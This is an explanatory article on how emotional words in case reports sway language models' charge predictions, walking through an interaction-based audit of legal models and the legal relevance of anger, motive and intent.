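# How emotional wording sways language models' judgements of conduct

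## What counts as an emotional shortcut

Large language models learn from large amounts of human writing to predict the next word. Researchers also use them to classify conduct, meaning what a person did and what it caused. A model may name the offence in a case report, rate how acceptable an act was, or identify posts that break a platform's rules. These texts often contain emotional wording, meaning words that name or convey a feeling, such as "anger", "viciously" or "heartbroken". A model takes an emotional shortcut when such words change its answer, even though the answer should depend only on the conduct.

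Here is a short case report.

> Late in the evening Andy insulted Bob. The two men started to fight. Andy punched Bob, and Bob fell into a coma.

And here are the same events with anger words.

> Late in the evening Andy insulted Bob. Dissatisfaction and anger spread between them, and the two men started to fight. In his anger Andy punched Bob, and Bob fell into a coma.

The angry version condenses a report that Chen, Huang and colleagues gave to two legal language models in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (2026). The plain version leaves out the feelings but keeps the insult, the fight, the punch and the coma. If the law defines assault by the act and the injury, Andy should get the same verdict on both versions. The model may still become surer of "assault" without changing its answer, or it may name a different offence, which may or may not be a mistake.

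### Charge prediction and log-odds

Finding the right label for Andy's punch is an example of charge prediction, which means naming the offence from a written description of the facts. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is part of legal judgment prediction, which also covers the applicable law articles and the prison term. The researchers tested seven recent models on 4,000 cases from CAIL2018, a standard collection of Chinese criminal cases with more than 200 possible charges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest macro-F1, at 0.84, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.68. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and false labels and gives rare and common charges equal weight, with 1 as a perfect score. So even strong models confuse charges fairly often.

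Lu and colleagues also point out that such collections contain only cases that prosecutors chose to bring. Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010. The model therefore learns to identify which offence was committed but hardly ever to judge whether there was one, so an emotional word is most likely to affect its answer when two charges are similar.

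For each possible answer a model produces a probability *p*. Much of the work on shortcuts converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). This is zero at even chances, positive above and negative below, and separate pieces of evidence add up on it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, prove that under some simplifying assumptions a model's log-odds split into two terms:

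$$\text{model's log-odds} = \text{log-odds from the content alone} + \lambda(s)$$

$$\lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{assault})}{P(s \mid \text{not assault})}$$

Here *s* is the state of the cue, such as "anger words present" or "anger words absent", and the probabilities are frequencies in the training data.

Suppose that 40% of the assault reports in the training data contain anger words, compared with 20% of the other reports. The presence of anger words then changes the log-odds of assault by log(0.4/0.2) = 0.693, and their absence changes them by log(0.6/0.8) = −0.288. If the conduct alone makes assault 40% likely (log-odds of −0.405), the model gives assault a probability of 33% when the report has no anger words (log-odds of −0.693) and 57% when it has them (log-odds of 0.288). If the conduct alone makes assault 95% likely, the probabilities are 93% and 97%. The difference in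 log-odds is 0.981 in both cases, but the wording changes the answer only in the first, where the probability crosses 50%.

The main assumption behind the split is that, once we know whether an incident was an assault, the anger words carry no further information about the other facts. Real reports probably don't fully meet this assumption, since a furious attacker may also land more blows. The formula is therefore a good way to think about a shortcut, but only a rough guide to the size of any particular one.

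### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. Researchers had studied the problem under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, before Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) offered a unifying account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their best-known example, a network recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach, because most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

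Such rules survive because the usual test cannot detect them. Developers commonly split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any feature that accompanies the right answer in training also accompanies it in the test. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. A network could use shape, the number of white pixels, or position in the picture, and all three rules worked on their data. The rules give different answers only under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets in use. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to new positions, their network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had used position.

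In Andy's case, a model could be following the rule "a punch and a coma mean assault" or the rule "anger words mean assault". Reports from the same courts may not distinguish the two, but reports from a police force whose officers never record feelings, or always record them, would.

Somebody still has to decide which rule is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is subjective, though nobody disagrees in the stars and moons example. In law, there is more to base the decision on. An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, argued that a charge prediction model for a civil-law country should conform to the theory its judges apply, which for nearly all criminal judges in China is the Four Elements Theory. They did not consider high accuracy sufficient, and most of the models they examined failed two of their three principles. Watson,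 Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, likewise describe shortcuts as correlations with no causal or conceptual relation to the task.

Under the definition used here, a cue is a shortcut if it is no reason for the answer, even if relying on it never makes a model fail under shift. Such failure is a symptom of relying on a shortcut. If anger words always accompanied assault in every court, a model that relied on them would never fail a test, but Andy could still object that the court should judge him on the punch, and under this definition he would be right. The same word can be a shortcut for one offence and proper evidence for another, since some legal rules depend on the accused's emotional state.

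### Four sources of emotional wording

It matters whose emotion is in the text, because deleting the words removes something different each time.

**The accused's reported feelings.** These include Andy's anger and also remorse, which usually enters through the accused's own account. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors and related the severity of their judgements to three factors: the emotional pull of the defendant's statement, the remorse in it, and the fit between the defendant's background and the juror's ideology. Emotion or remorse sometimes swayed the simulated jurors, but a statement could also make them distrustful. Removing words for these feelings from a report also removes a claim about the accused, which may be true and may even matter.

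**The feelings of the victim or the public.** A report may describe a family's grief or a neighbourhood's outrage. These feelings can push a judgement in either direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added vivid distress to moral dilemmas, but gave it to the people whom a rule-breaking act would help. The researchers expected this to make the act look more acceptable. Describing the suffering that the act caused would probably have the opposite effect. A victim's distress can also be part of the harm, so describing it is sometimes part of describing the conduct itself.

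**The writer's loaded adjectives.** Chen and colleagues include a fraud report whose writer calls the defendant "cunning". The word conveys the writer's attitude, not a feeling held by anyone in the story. It may also convey a verdict, since Watson and colleagues note that people who write court decisions can select and present the facts in light of an outcome they already know. Deleting "cunning" usually leaves the events unchanged, so loaded adjectives are the cleanest of the four to test.

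**The tone of the person asking.** A user may be furious while asking a neutral question. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models by putting a short first-person sentence expressing one of six emotions before otherwise unchanged questions. The questions ranged from school mathematics and medical exams to everyday social reasoning. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the neutral baseline, though it varied more on the social questions. On the medical questions, "extremely angry" had little more effect than "angry". None of the tests asked a model to judge an offence, so the result does not carry over directly to charge prediction, but it suggests that the effects of a user's emotions and a defendant's emotions need to be tested separately.

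One report can combine several of these. Another of Chen and colleagues' cases describes a killing with a kitchen knife. The accused unleashes his anger, the people around him tremble, and the writer says he attacks "viciously". An experimenter who deletes all three at once will not learn which of them affected the model's judgement.

The list does not include the model's own feelings, if it has any, though a list for people would include theirs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) cites psychological work from 1998 in which anger induced by experimenters led people to assign more blame in legal-style stories. Instructions about accountability weakened the effect. Those people felt the anger themselves, but in Andy's case it is a word in the text, and a model can respond to a word because of the words that appeared around it in the training data.

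*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. Artificially strengthening some of these patterns changed what the model did. The patterns also track other people's emotions, for example when the model reads a desperate email. The researchers call this "functional emotions" and state that it does not show whether a model feels anything. A commentary, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), asks what it would take for such states to serve the functions that emotions serve in humans. One can compare a model's answers to the two reports about Andy without settling these questions.

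### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about emotional wording may have any of these in mind:

1. The cue adds to the score.
2. The cue changes the decision.
3. The changed decision is wrong.

To show that a cue adds to the score, a researcher has to measure the score with and without it. Chen and colleagues did this for the angry report in their audit of legal models. They found that "dissatisfaction" alone contributed 0.30 to one model's log-odds score for "assault", although all 16 annotators had marked the word as irrelevant. The model still reached the correct verdict, and the size of the contribution isn't enough to tell whether the verdict would have been different without the word.

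To measure changed decisions, researchers use paired edits, which are two versions of a text that differ only in the cue under test. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. It depends on how strong the cue is and how many cases are close to the decision threshold, as the 40% and 95% examples showed. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, report both kinds of effect for the same texts. They had models rate groups of very similar claims about what someone deserves, some reasonable and some not, with and without an added emotion. With a negative emotion, Gemini 3 Flash rated the reasonable and unreasonable claims closer together in 58% of the groups but put them in the wrong order in only 4%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 51% and 20%, so Gemini would look worse if only the narrowing were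 counted.

"Wrong order" makes sense there because the claims came with labels. Many everyday disputes have no labels, so a changed answer may be a reasonable response to new information. Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 contested situations on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.82 for the original texts, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. They suggest that people may read a negative feeling as a hint of extenuating circumstances. Four raters are too few to set a standard, and they disagreed. Negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. But if the suggestion is right, a model that becomes more lenient towards a remorseful narrator could be making the same inference as some people.

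A flip can even correct a mistake. In the calculation above, the model gave assault a probability of 33% on the plain report and 57% on the angry one. If Andy did commit assault, the anger words turned a wrong answer into a right one. In cases that resemble the training data, this should happen more often than the reverse, because the words do predict the charge there. Whether the 57% answer is an error depends on how the law defines assault and whether Andy's anger is relevant to that definition.

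## How much each word adds to a verdict in an assault case

Chen and colleagues found that "dissatisfaction" added 0.30 to the model's score for "assault". They ran one short report through the model about a thousand times, blanking out parts of the report in every possible combination, and used the scores to work out how much each phrase and each group of phrases contributed. Then they compared the result with what people trained in law thought should matter.

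### From one report to 1,024 scores

The audit covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). SaulLM-7B-Instruct specialises in English-language law and BAI-Law-13B in Chinese law. Qwen2.5-14B-Base and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are general-purpose models. For the assault case, the researchers took a report from CAIL2018 and cut it to essentials such as the time, the people and the events. They gave BAI-Law the Chinese text and SaulLM an English translation. They asked which crime Andy had committed, requested a one-word answer, and ended the prompt with "The specific charge is", so the model had to name the charge straight away.

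A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the charge consists of $m$ tokens and the model gives the $t$-th of them the probability $p_t$, the score is

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

When the charge is a single token, the score is its log-odds. For longer charges, the score only approximates the log-odds of the whole charge. For example, two tokens with a probability of 50% each give a score of 0, but the model would produce the pair only 25% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.10.

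Two senior lawyers picked ten phrases from each report. In the assault case these were "suddenly became tense", "dissatisfaction", "anger", "began to", "fight chaotically", "anger" again, "unwillingness", "threw a punch", "causing" and "fall into a coma". The rest of the text, including Andy's insult, never changed. Each phrase can be visible or blank, which makes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 versions. Twenty phrases would make more than a million versions, so the method only works for short texts or a small selection of phrases.

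A model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. To blank a phrase, Chen and colleagues replaced its embeddings with a fixed list of numbers. Unlike deletion, this removed the phrase without shortening the sentence.

### AND effects and OR effects

Suppose a report has only two phrases, "punch" and "anger". The model's score for assault is 0 when both are blank, 0.8 when only "punch" is visible, 0.1 when only "anger" is visible, and 1.2 when both are. The separate contributions add up to 0.9, so 0.3 of the 1.2 is left over. This remainder is an interaction, the part of a model's score that a set of phrases contributes beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. It is an AND effect because it appears only when "punch" and "anger" are both visible.

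For larger sets the calculation alternates between adding and subtracting. If *S* is a set of phrases and *T* runs through all its subsets, including the empty one, then

$$I_{\text{AND}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{and}}(T)$$

where $v_{\text{and}}(T)$ is the score when only the phrases in *T* are visible, or more exactly the part of that score that goes to AND effects. In the example all of it does, and the formula gives 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), which supplies much of the theory behind the audit, takes this quantity from John Harsanyi's work of 1963 on cooperative games. There it measures what a group of players earns together beyond what its smaller groups earn.

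AND effects describe redundant phrases awkwardly. In another report, "punch" alone might score 0.8, "anger" alone 0.3, and both together still only 0.8. With AND effects only, one has to say that "anger" adds 0.3 and that the pair then takes 0.3 away. It is simpler to say that either phrase is enough to add 0.3 and that "punch" adds a further 0.5. An effect that appears once as soon as any phrase in the set is visible is called an OR effect:

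$$I_{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T)$$

Here *N* is the set of all phrases, and *N* \ *T* is the set of phrases left visible when those in *T* are blank. For a single phrase, AND and OR mean the same thing.

Somebody has to decide how much of each score goes to which kind of effect. Chen and colleagues give each kind half of the score and then let an optimiser move an amount γ from one to the other, separately for every version of the text:

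$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - \gamma_T$$

The optimiser chooses the values of γ that minimise the total strength of all the effects, ignoring their signs. This favours short explanations. For the redundant report, the total is 1.4 with AND effects alone and 0.8 with the OR effect, so the optimiser chooses the OR effect. For ten phrases, the researchers count 2,048 effects, most of them close to zero. They kept those with more than 5% of the strength of the strongest effect, about 0.5% of all the effects.

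### Which effects count as reliable

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers, including three with more than eight years as criminal trial judges, sorted the phrases into three groups by majority vote. "Relevant" phrases were direct reasons for the charge, "irrelevant" phrases were not, and "forbidden" phrases were misleading, mainly because they described what someone else had done.

In the assault case, all 16 marked the fight, the punch, "causing" and the coma as relevant, and the tension, the dissatisfaction and the anger that spread between the two men as irrelevant. Three of them considered the anger in which Andy threw his punch relevant, and the majority's label of "irrelevant" can be questioned on legal grounds.

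An AND effect counts as reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR effect is shared equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' shares count as reliable. The overall measure is

$$\text{reliable share} = \frac{\text{total strength of the reliable effects}}{\text{total strength of all the effects kept}}$$

In the first two-phrase report, "punch" (0.8) and the pair (0.3) are reliable and "anger" (0.1) is not, so the reliable share is 1.1/1.2, or 92%.

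### The effects in the assault case

These are the main effects that Chen and colleagues describe for the two legal models. A dash means they do not discuss the effect for that model.

| Phrases | SaulLM-7B | BAI-Law-13B |
|---|---|---|
| "threw a punch" | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| "fight chaotically" or "threw a punch" | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| "threw a punch" and "fall into a coma" | 0.17 | – |
| "dissatisfaction" | 0.30 | – |
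| "anger" | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| "suddenly became tense" | – | 0.08 |
| Reliable share | 76.9% | 77.0% |

Both models named a correct charge, "assault" for SaulLM and "intentional injury" for BAI-Law. In both, the phrase describing the punch had a larger effect than any other phrase.

"Dissatisfaction" adds 0.30 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.30</sup> = 1.35, assuming that the charge is a single token. By itself, this would raise a probability of 50% to 57%, or one of 95% to 96%. The punch multiplies the odds by 2.2, and "anger" multiplies them by only 1.07. So "dissatisfaction" has more than a third of the punch's effect on the log-odds, while "anger", the word most people would worry about, has hardly any effect.

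The two models had almost the same reliable share, but their results differed much more in three further reports with emotional wording:

| Case | SaulLM-7B | BAI-Law-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Killing with a kitchen knife | 66.1% | 87.1% |
| Fraud by a "cunning" and "deceitful" defendant | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Theft through the victim's phone | 38.1% | 32.6% |

Emotion accounts for only part of the rest of each figure, because the unreliable effects also come from other phrases. In the killing, "extremely violent" added 0.41 to SaulLM's score. The annotators marked the phrase as irrelevant, though it describes how the man attacked rather than anyone's feelings. In the fraud, the effect of "false information" also counts as unreliable, although deceiving the victim is what makes taking the money a fraud.

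In the theft case, "greed" had one of the largest effects of any feeling, adding 1.17 to BAI-Law's score, enough to more than triple the odds. But BAI-Law was given the Chinese text, where the phrase translated as "greed" means "desire to steal". The model may therefore have responded to the mention of stealing, which almost names the charge.

The wider audit used 100 randomly selected reports from each of five collections, and more than half of the effects were unreliable. This result covers irrelevant phrases of every kind, so we cannot use it to estimate how common emotional shortcuts are.

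### Another person's acts and the victim's job

Some of the largest misplaced effects came from unemotional words about another person's actions. In one case, Andy and Bob quarrel with Charlie. Andy chases him with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob then hits him with a shovel, and Charlie dies. Both legal models, SaulLM and BAI-Law, correctly named assault or intentional injury as Andy's offence. In SaulLM, Andy's bite added 0.33 to the verdict and the slight injury added 0.47, but Bob's shovel added 0.93. The death, for which Bob was responsible, subtracted 1.04 in SaulLM and 0.43 in BAI-Law. The reliable share was 41.5% in SaulLM and 44.5% in BAI-Law.

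Chen and colleagues conclude that the models associate weapons and injuries with charges without tracking who did what. This is plausible for the shovel, but three of the 16 annotators marked Bob's blow as relevant to Andy's charge, perhaps because the two men were acting together.

In another case, two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home from work. SaulLM's answer was "robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, and "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. This is the audit's clearest evidence of a shortcut that changes decisions, because only his job changed, the job has no bearing on whether the men robbed him, and "not mentioned" is plainly wrong. BAI-Law's answer was "robbery" for all five jobs.

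The separate effect of each job does not explain why SaulLM changed its answer. "A judge" added 0.19 to the score for robbery, "a policeman" 0.16 and "a lawyer" 0.13. "A programmer" added the most, 0.20, but the model stopped answering "robbery". The reliable share does not explain the change either, since it was 81.4% for the judge, when the model answered correctly, and 84.0% for the volunteer, when it answered incorrectly.

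The joint effects of larger sets of words may be part of the explanation. The joint effect of the job, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. But a decision also depends on the competing answers. The researchers decomposed the score for "robbery" in every version, so their analysis could miss anything that made "not mentioned" more likely.

A model's answer can change without its verdict changing. In a case of theft from a postal warehouse, SaulLM's answer changed from "larceny" to "theft" when the defendant was a programmer instead of a lawyer, but these are names for much the same offence.

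### What deleting a word would change

For a defendant, it matters most whether the score would be different if the report did not mention the anger. This difference can be computed from the effects. Deleting a phrase *i* removes every AND effect whose set contains it, plus the OR effect that belongs to it alone. OR effects that it shares with other phrases remain, because the other phrases still trigger them:

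$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} I_{\text{AND}}(S) + I_{\text{OR}}(\{i\})$$

Deleting "anger" from the first two-phrase report lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.8, because it removes the word's own 0.1 and the 0.3 that it contributes together with "punch". A third of the score therefore depended on "anger". The reliable share was still 92%, because a set that mixes "anger" with "punch" counts as reliable.

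The measure can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In the redundant report, the score is 0.8 with or without "anger". But the measure assigns half of the OR effect of 0.3 to "anger" and counts that half as unreliable, so the reliable share is 0.65/0.8, or 81%. This is a worse result than for the report in which "anger" supplies a third of the score.

The same thing happens with real effects. In the killing case, "viciously" alone added an unreliable 0.05 to BAI-Law's score, while "viciously" and "with a kitchen knife" together added another 0.24, which counts as reliable. This case has the highest reliable share of the emotional reports, at 87.1%, partly because most of the adverb's effect depended on the knife. In the assault case, SaulLM had a similar but smaller AND effect of 0.04 for "dissatisfaction", the punch and the coma together.

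The rule has some merit. Chen and colleagues give the example of "not bad", where the two words together have a meaning that neither has alone, and it would be odd to call half of that meaning irrelevant. An adverb like "viciously" may also give the model information about how the man used the knife. But then the effect is reliable only if the model draws the right conclusion from the adverb, and the rule does not test whether it does.

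The researchers do divide OR effects equally among their phrases, citing the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing joint earnings among players. If they did the same with AND effects, "anger" would get 0.1 plus half of 0.3, and the reliable share in the first report would be 79%. If the annotators had marked "anger" as forbidden instead of irrelevant, the whole pair would count as unreliable and the share would be 67%. The low figures in the shovel case are partly due to the labels, because a forbidden phrase disqualifies every AND effect it is part of, while an irrelevant phrase does so only when no relevant phrase accompanies it.

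The search for the shortest explanation may have several equally good solutions. For example, the four scores for the first report can also be reproduced with effects of 0.7 for "punch", 0 for "anger" alone, 0.4 for both together and 0.1 for either. The total strength is still 1.2, but the separate effect of "anger" is 0 instead of 0.1, and the reliable share is 96% instead of 92%. Deleting "anger" still changes the score by 0.4. With ten phrases the search may or may not have a single best solution, but the deletion effect is safer to rely on because it does not depend on how the scores are divided.

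The effect of deleting "dissatisfaction" in the assault case is unknown. It would include the 0.30, the 0.04 and the AND effects of 510 other sets that contain the word, some of which may be negative. The factor of 1.35 reflects only one term in this sum, so the word's full effect could be larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues also suggest rewarding models for a high reliable share during training, but a model could then raise that share without becoming less sensitive to the word.

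### Effects that cancel

Bob's shovel raised SaulLM's score for Andy by 0.93, and the death lowered it by 1.04. The two effects nearly cancel, but the reliable share uses absolute values, so together they count as 1.97 of unreliable reasoning. If they were the only effects involving Bob, blanking out both would have raised the score by 0.11.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the effects cancel by comparing their net total with their total strength. Effects of 1.0 and −0.8, for instance, have a net total of 0.2 and a total strength of 1.8, so 89% of the strength cancels. The share that cancels exceeded 60% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. It reached 98% for Qwen on cases from the European Court of Human Rights but was 30% for SaulLM on the same collection.

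They interpret cancellation as a sign of ambiguity or noise in the model's judgement. Some of it probably is, but a careful lawyer would also treat some facts as evidence for a charge and others as evidence against it. A death should make simple assault less likely, because it points to manslaughter or murder. The negative sign was therefore correct for a person who had caused the death, but SaulLM mistakenly applied Bob's result to Andy.

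The reliable share of 76.9% in SaulLM's assault case is a share of the strongest effects only, not of everything that the model responds to. The 50 strongest effects had an average strength of 0.078 and a combined strength of 3.9. The remaining 1,998 averaged only 0.005, but their combined strength was about 10. These small effects presumably offset one another in most versions of the text.

### Can a model read a report with holes in it?

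All the effects come from texts that nobody would write. In 62% of the 1,024 versions, at least five of the ten phrases are blank. This is a particular problem for the effects of single words. The 0.30 for "dissatisfaction" comes from comparing a report that shows only that phrase with one in which all ten are blank, so neither report mentions the fight, the punch or the coma. The deletion effect compares the full report with one that has a single gap, which is much closer to what a court would give a model.

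In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly found a brain tumour in a scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture, although the tumour was still visible. An explanation based on such answers would make the irrelevant parts look like evidence of a tumour. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions with words replaced by a meaningless string. In their experience, the distortion depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

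Language models that generate text from left to right have a weakness here because they never learn to treat padding tokens or zeroed embeddings as missing information. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learned by filling in masked tokens, so it does treat a mask that way. Chen and colleagues used neither padding tokens nor zeroed embeddings, and instead trained the replacement numbers. But they trained these numbers to produce the fewest strong effects, and a replacement that gives a tidy explanation may not represent missing information to the model.

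"A day's work" added 0.67 to SaulLM's score for robbery, more than three times as much as "a judge" and more than twice as much as "dissatisfaction" added in the assault case. A bias about working days is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps any ordinary phrase makes a half-blank report easier to read and so raises the model's score for the charge. The same effect could account for part of the 0.30 that "dissatisfaction" added. Replacing "dissatisfaction" with a neutral word and repeating the measurement would test this.

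The researchers defend their method by arguing that blanking is common in the field, that other well-known methods also use about ten phrases, and that the phrases can be chosen sensibly. This answers the objection that the method takes too much computation, but not the objection that the texts are unnatural. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to the wording of prompts, acknowledges more openly that every way of blanking has weaknesses and that fixed replacement values can give a model artificial information. It uses a mask token and treats this as a clean solution, but a model not trained with such a token could misinterpret it too.

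The distortion may be fixable. Sridhar and colleagues left their models unchanged and fitted a simple linear correction to the outputs, to bring the answers on incomplete inputs closer to those on complete ones. This reduced the distortion for images, text and tables. Nobody appears to have tried it on the legal audit.

### What a good fit proves

Another defence is that the effects reproduce the model's scores almost perfectly, but algebra guarantees part of this fit. Four scores determine the four numbers in the two-phrase example, and any 1,024 scores can be written as sums of AND and OR effects, even if they come from a random number generator. A perfect fit with the full list of effects is therefore not evidence of how a model works.

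A good fit with a short list is more informative, because a short list would not fit random scores well. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) tested this for a small language model, BERT, on sentences of 15 tokens. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) extended the tests to a range of networks, including language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and Ren also worked on the legal audit. With ten phrases per text, the 100 strongest effects explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and the average number of strong effects ranged from about 10 to 79 across models.

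They also give two conditions under which to expect short lists. On average, the score has to rise as more phrases become visible, and the rise has to be smooth. They find that most inputs meet both conditions. Their bound also depends on how much the positive and negative effects cancel, which they measured but could not derive from theory.

This is good evidence that a short list of effects can summarise how the scores respond to blanking. It doesn't show that SaulLM reads the blanked texts as intended, because the effects were fitted to its scores on those same texts. If SaulLM misreads a report with nine blanks, the effects will reflect that error.

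Zhang and colleagues also found that different language models share many of their effects, especially those of single phrases and pairs. They then tested whether a second network, trained on the test examples, had the same effects as the first. Measured by total strength, the two networks shared more than 70% of single-input effects, compared with 33% of the effects of sets of six inputs. This makes it less likely that a single word's effect is just a quirk of one model. But the networks would also share a shortcut that works on both the training and the test examples, such as position in the stars and moons task.

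It is also unclear what an effect represents. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), the source of the audit's method for finding short explanations, notes that the concepts inside a network have no accepted definition and uses interactions as a simplified one. Chen and colleagues are similarly careful when they write that one can "roughly consider" each effect an inference pattern, but less so when they describe the effects as the model's justifications for its verdict. An effect of 0.30 for "dissatisfaction" describes how the score changes when the input changes, but does not identify a step in the model's reasoning.

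### Correct verdicts and added emotions

Chen and colleagues analysed only reports that the models had judged correctly. This suits their aim of showing that a correct verdict can rest partly on the wrong phrases. However, the emotional cases cannot show how often such phrases cause mistakes, because any report in which emotional wording led a model to the wrong charge would have been left out.

Half of the ten phrases in the assault case describe a mood or a feeling. Such emotional wording was probably not in the court records. The researchers removed details that did not matter for the judgement, then added emotional phrases to see whether the models would respond. This explains why the account of the killing reads more like a novel than a case file, with an atmosphere that seems to freeze. The audit therefore shows that the two legal models respond to such words, but not how often real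 reports contain them. The added words probably also carry more weight in a report of a few sentences than they would in a full record.

The models are small by current standards, and none is among the seven recent models that Lu and colleagues tested on charge prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of strong effects stays about the same from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, but a larger model could have just as few strong effects and base them on better phrases. Auditing the leading commercial models this way would be difficult because the method needs access to a model's embeddings.

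The prompt also limits the conclusions, because it made the models name the charge immediately. Chen and colleagues found that single phrases and small sets of phrases dominated the effects, and they take this as evidence against the belief that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. But the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the audit had learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and the prompt gave it no opportunity to do so. A model that first lists who did what to whom might give less weight to Bob's shovel or Andy's dissatisfaction.

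The researchers had each report with and without the added emotional phrases, so they could have measured the phrases' effect more directly. Running the model on both versions, with no text blanked out, would have shown how much the additions changed the score and whether they changed the charge. A third run with neutral additions of the same length would have separated the effect of the emotion from the effect of the extra words.

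## When anger is relevant in law

Whether the anger words in Andy's report should affect a model's judgement at all depends on the law, which varies by offence and country. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this variation by having their experts choose simple, uncontroversial cases. In one of their examples, Andy stabs Bob to death "during a conflict", and they treat the conflict as irrelevant to the charge of murder because it only explains why Andy did it. But in England and the United States, why someone killed can determine whether the crime is murder or manslaughter.

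### Motive and intent

Intent is what a person means to do or bring about, and motive is why. Someone who punches a man out of jealousy and someone who does it for money have different motives but may have the same intent. Most violent offences require intent or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) but no particular motive.

Court judgments often state both the accused's emotion and their intent. In 2025 the Taiwan High Court Taichung Branch, in its judgment *113年度上易字第929號*, dismissed an appeal against a conviction for injury. According to the judgment, the accused became dissatisfied with another man over a trifle and then, with intent to injure, struck him on the cheek and chest. The intent is an element of the offence, so the prosecution must prove it. The dissatisfaction is only the motive, and the conviction could stand without it. The judgment uses the same Chinese word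 that Chen and colleagues translated as "dissatisfaction" in Andy's report.

Anger can still be evidence of intent. If Andy says he only meant to push Bob away, testimony that Andy was in a rage makes this harder to believe. But other evidence is usually better. In the Sanmenxia Municipal Government's *行政复议决定书* (2023), a ruling on a fine for a scuffle over a parcel, the applicant quotes national guidance on how police and prosecutors should infer intent. They should consider how the conflict began, who was at fault for its escalation, whether anyone used a weapon or clearly excessive force, and whether anyone called in others to fight. The list is open-ended but does not mention emotion.

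We can put a limit on the weight that anger deserves as evidence of intent. Suppose that reports of deliberate punches mention anger *L* times as often as reports of accidental ones. The anger words then add log *L* to the log-odds of intent. Let *p* be the probability of intent and *q* the probability that the conduct meets every other requirement of the offence. If the two are independent, the probability of the offence is *pq*, and for small changes

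$$\frac{\text{change in log-odds of the offence}}{\text{change in log-odds of intent}} \approx \frac{1-p}{1-pq}$$

This fraction is never more than 1, so the anger words should never add more than log *L* to the score for the offence. With *L* = 1.5, *p* = 80% and *q* = 50%, they raise the probability of intent from 80% to 86% and of the offence from 40% to 43%. The log-odds rise by 0.41 for intent but only 0.12 for the offence. If the report already makes the intent certain, the anger words should add nothing, even if the other requirements are in doubt.

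### When anger reduces murder to manslaughter

For some killings, the killer's emotional state is part of the legal test. Under section 54 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person who would otherwise be guilty of murder is guilty of manslaughter if

1. the killing resulted from a loss of self-control,
2. the loss of self-control had a "qualifying trigger", and
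3. a person of the same sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way in the same circumstances.

Section 55 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* defines what can trigger the loss of control. The killer must have feared serious violence from the victim, or something done or said must have created extremely grave circumstances and given the killer a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged, or both. Clough (2010) points out in *Loss of self-control as a defence* that the loss of control can therefore come from fear as well as anger. The defence replaced provocation, which the Act's explanatory notes describe as a loss of self-control over things said or done that would have made a reasonable person do the same.

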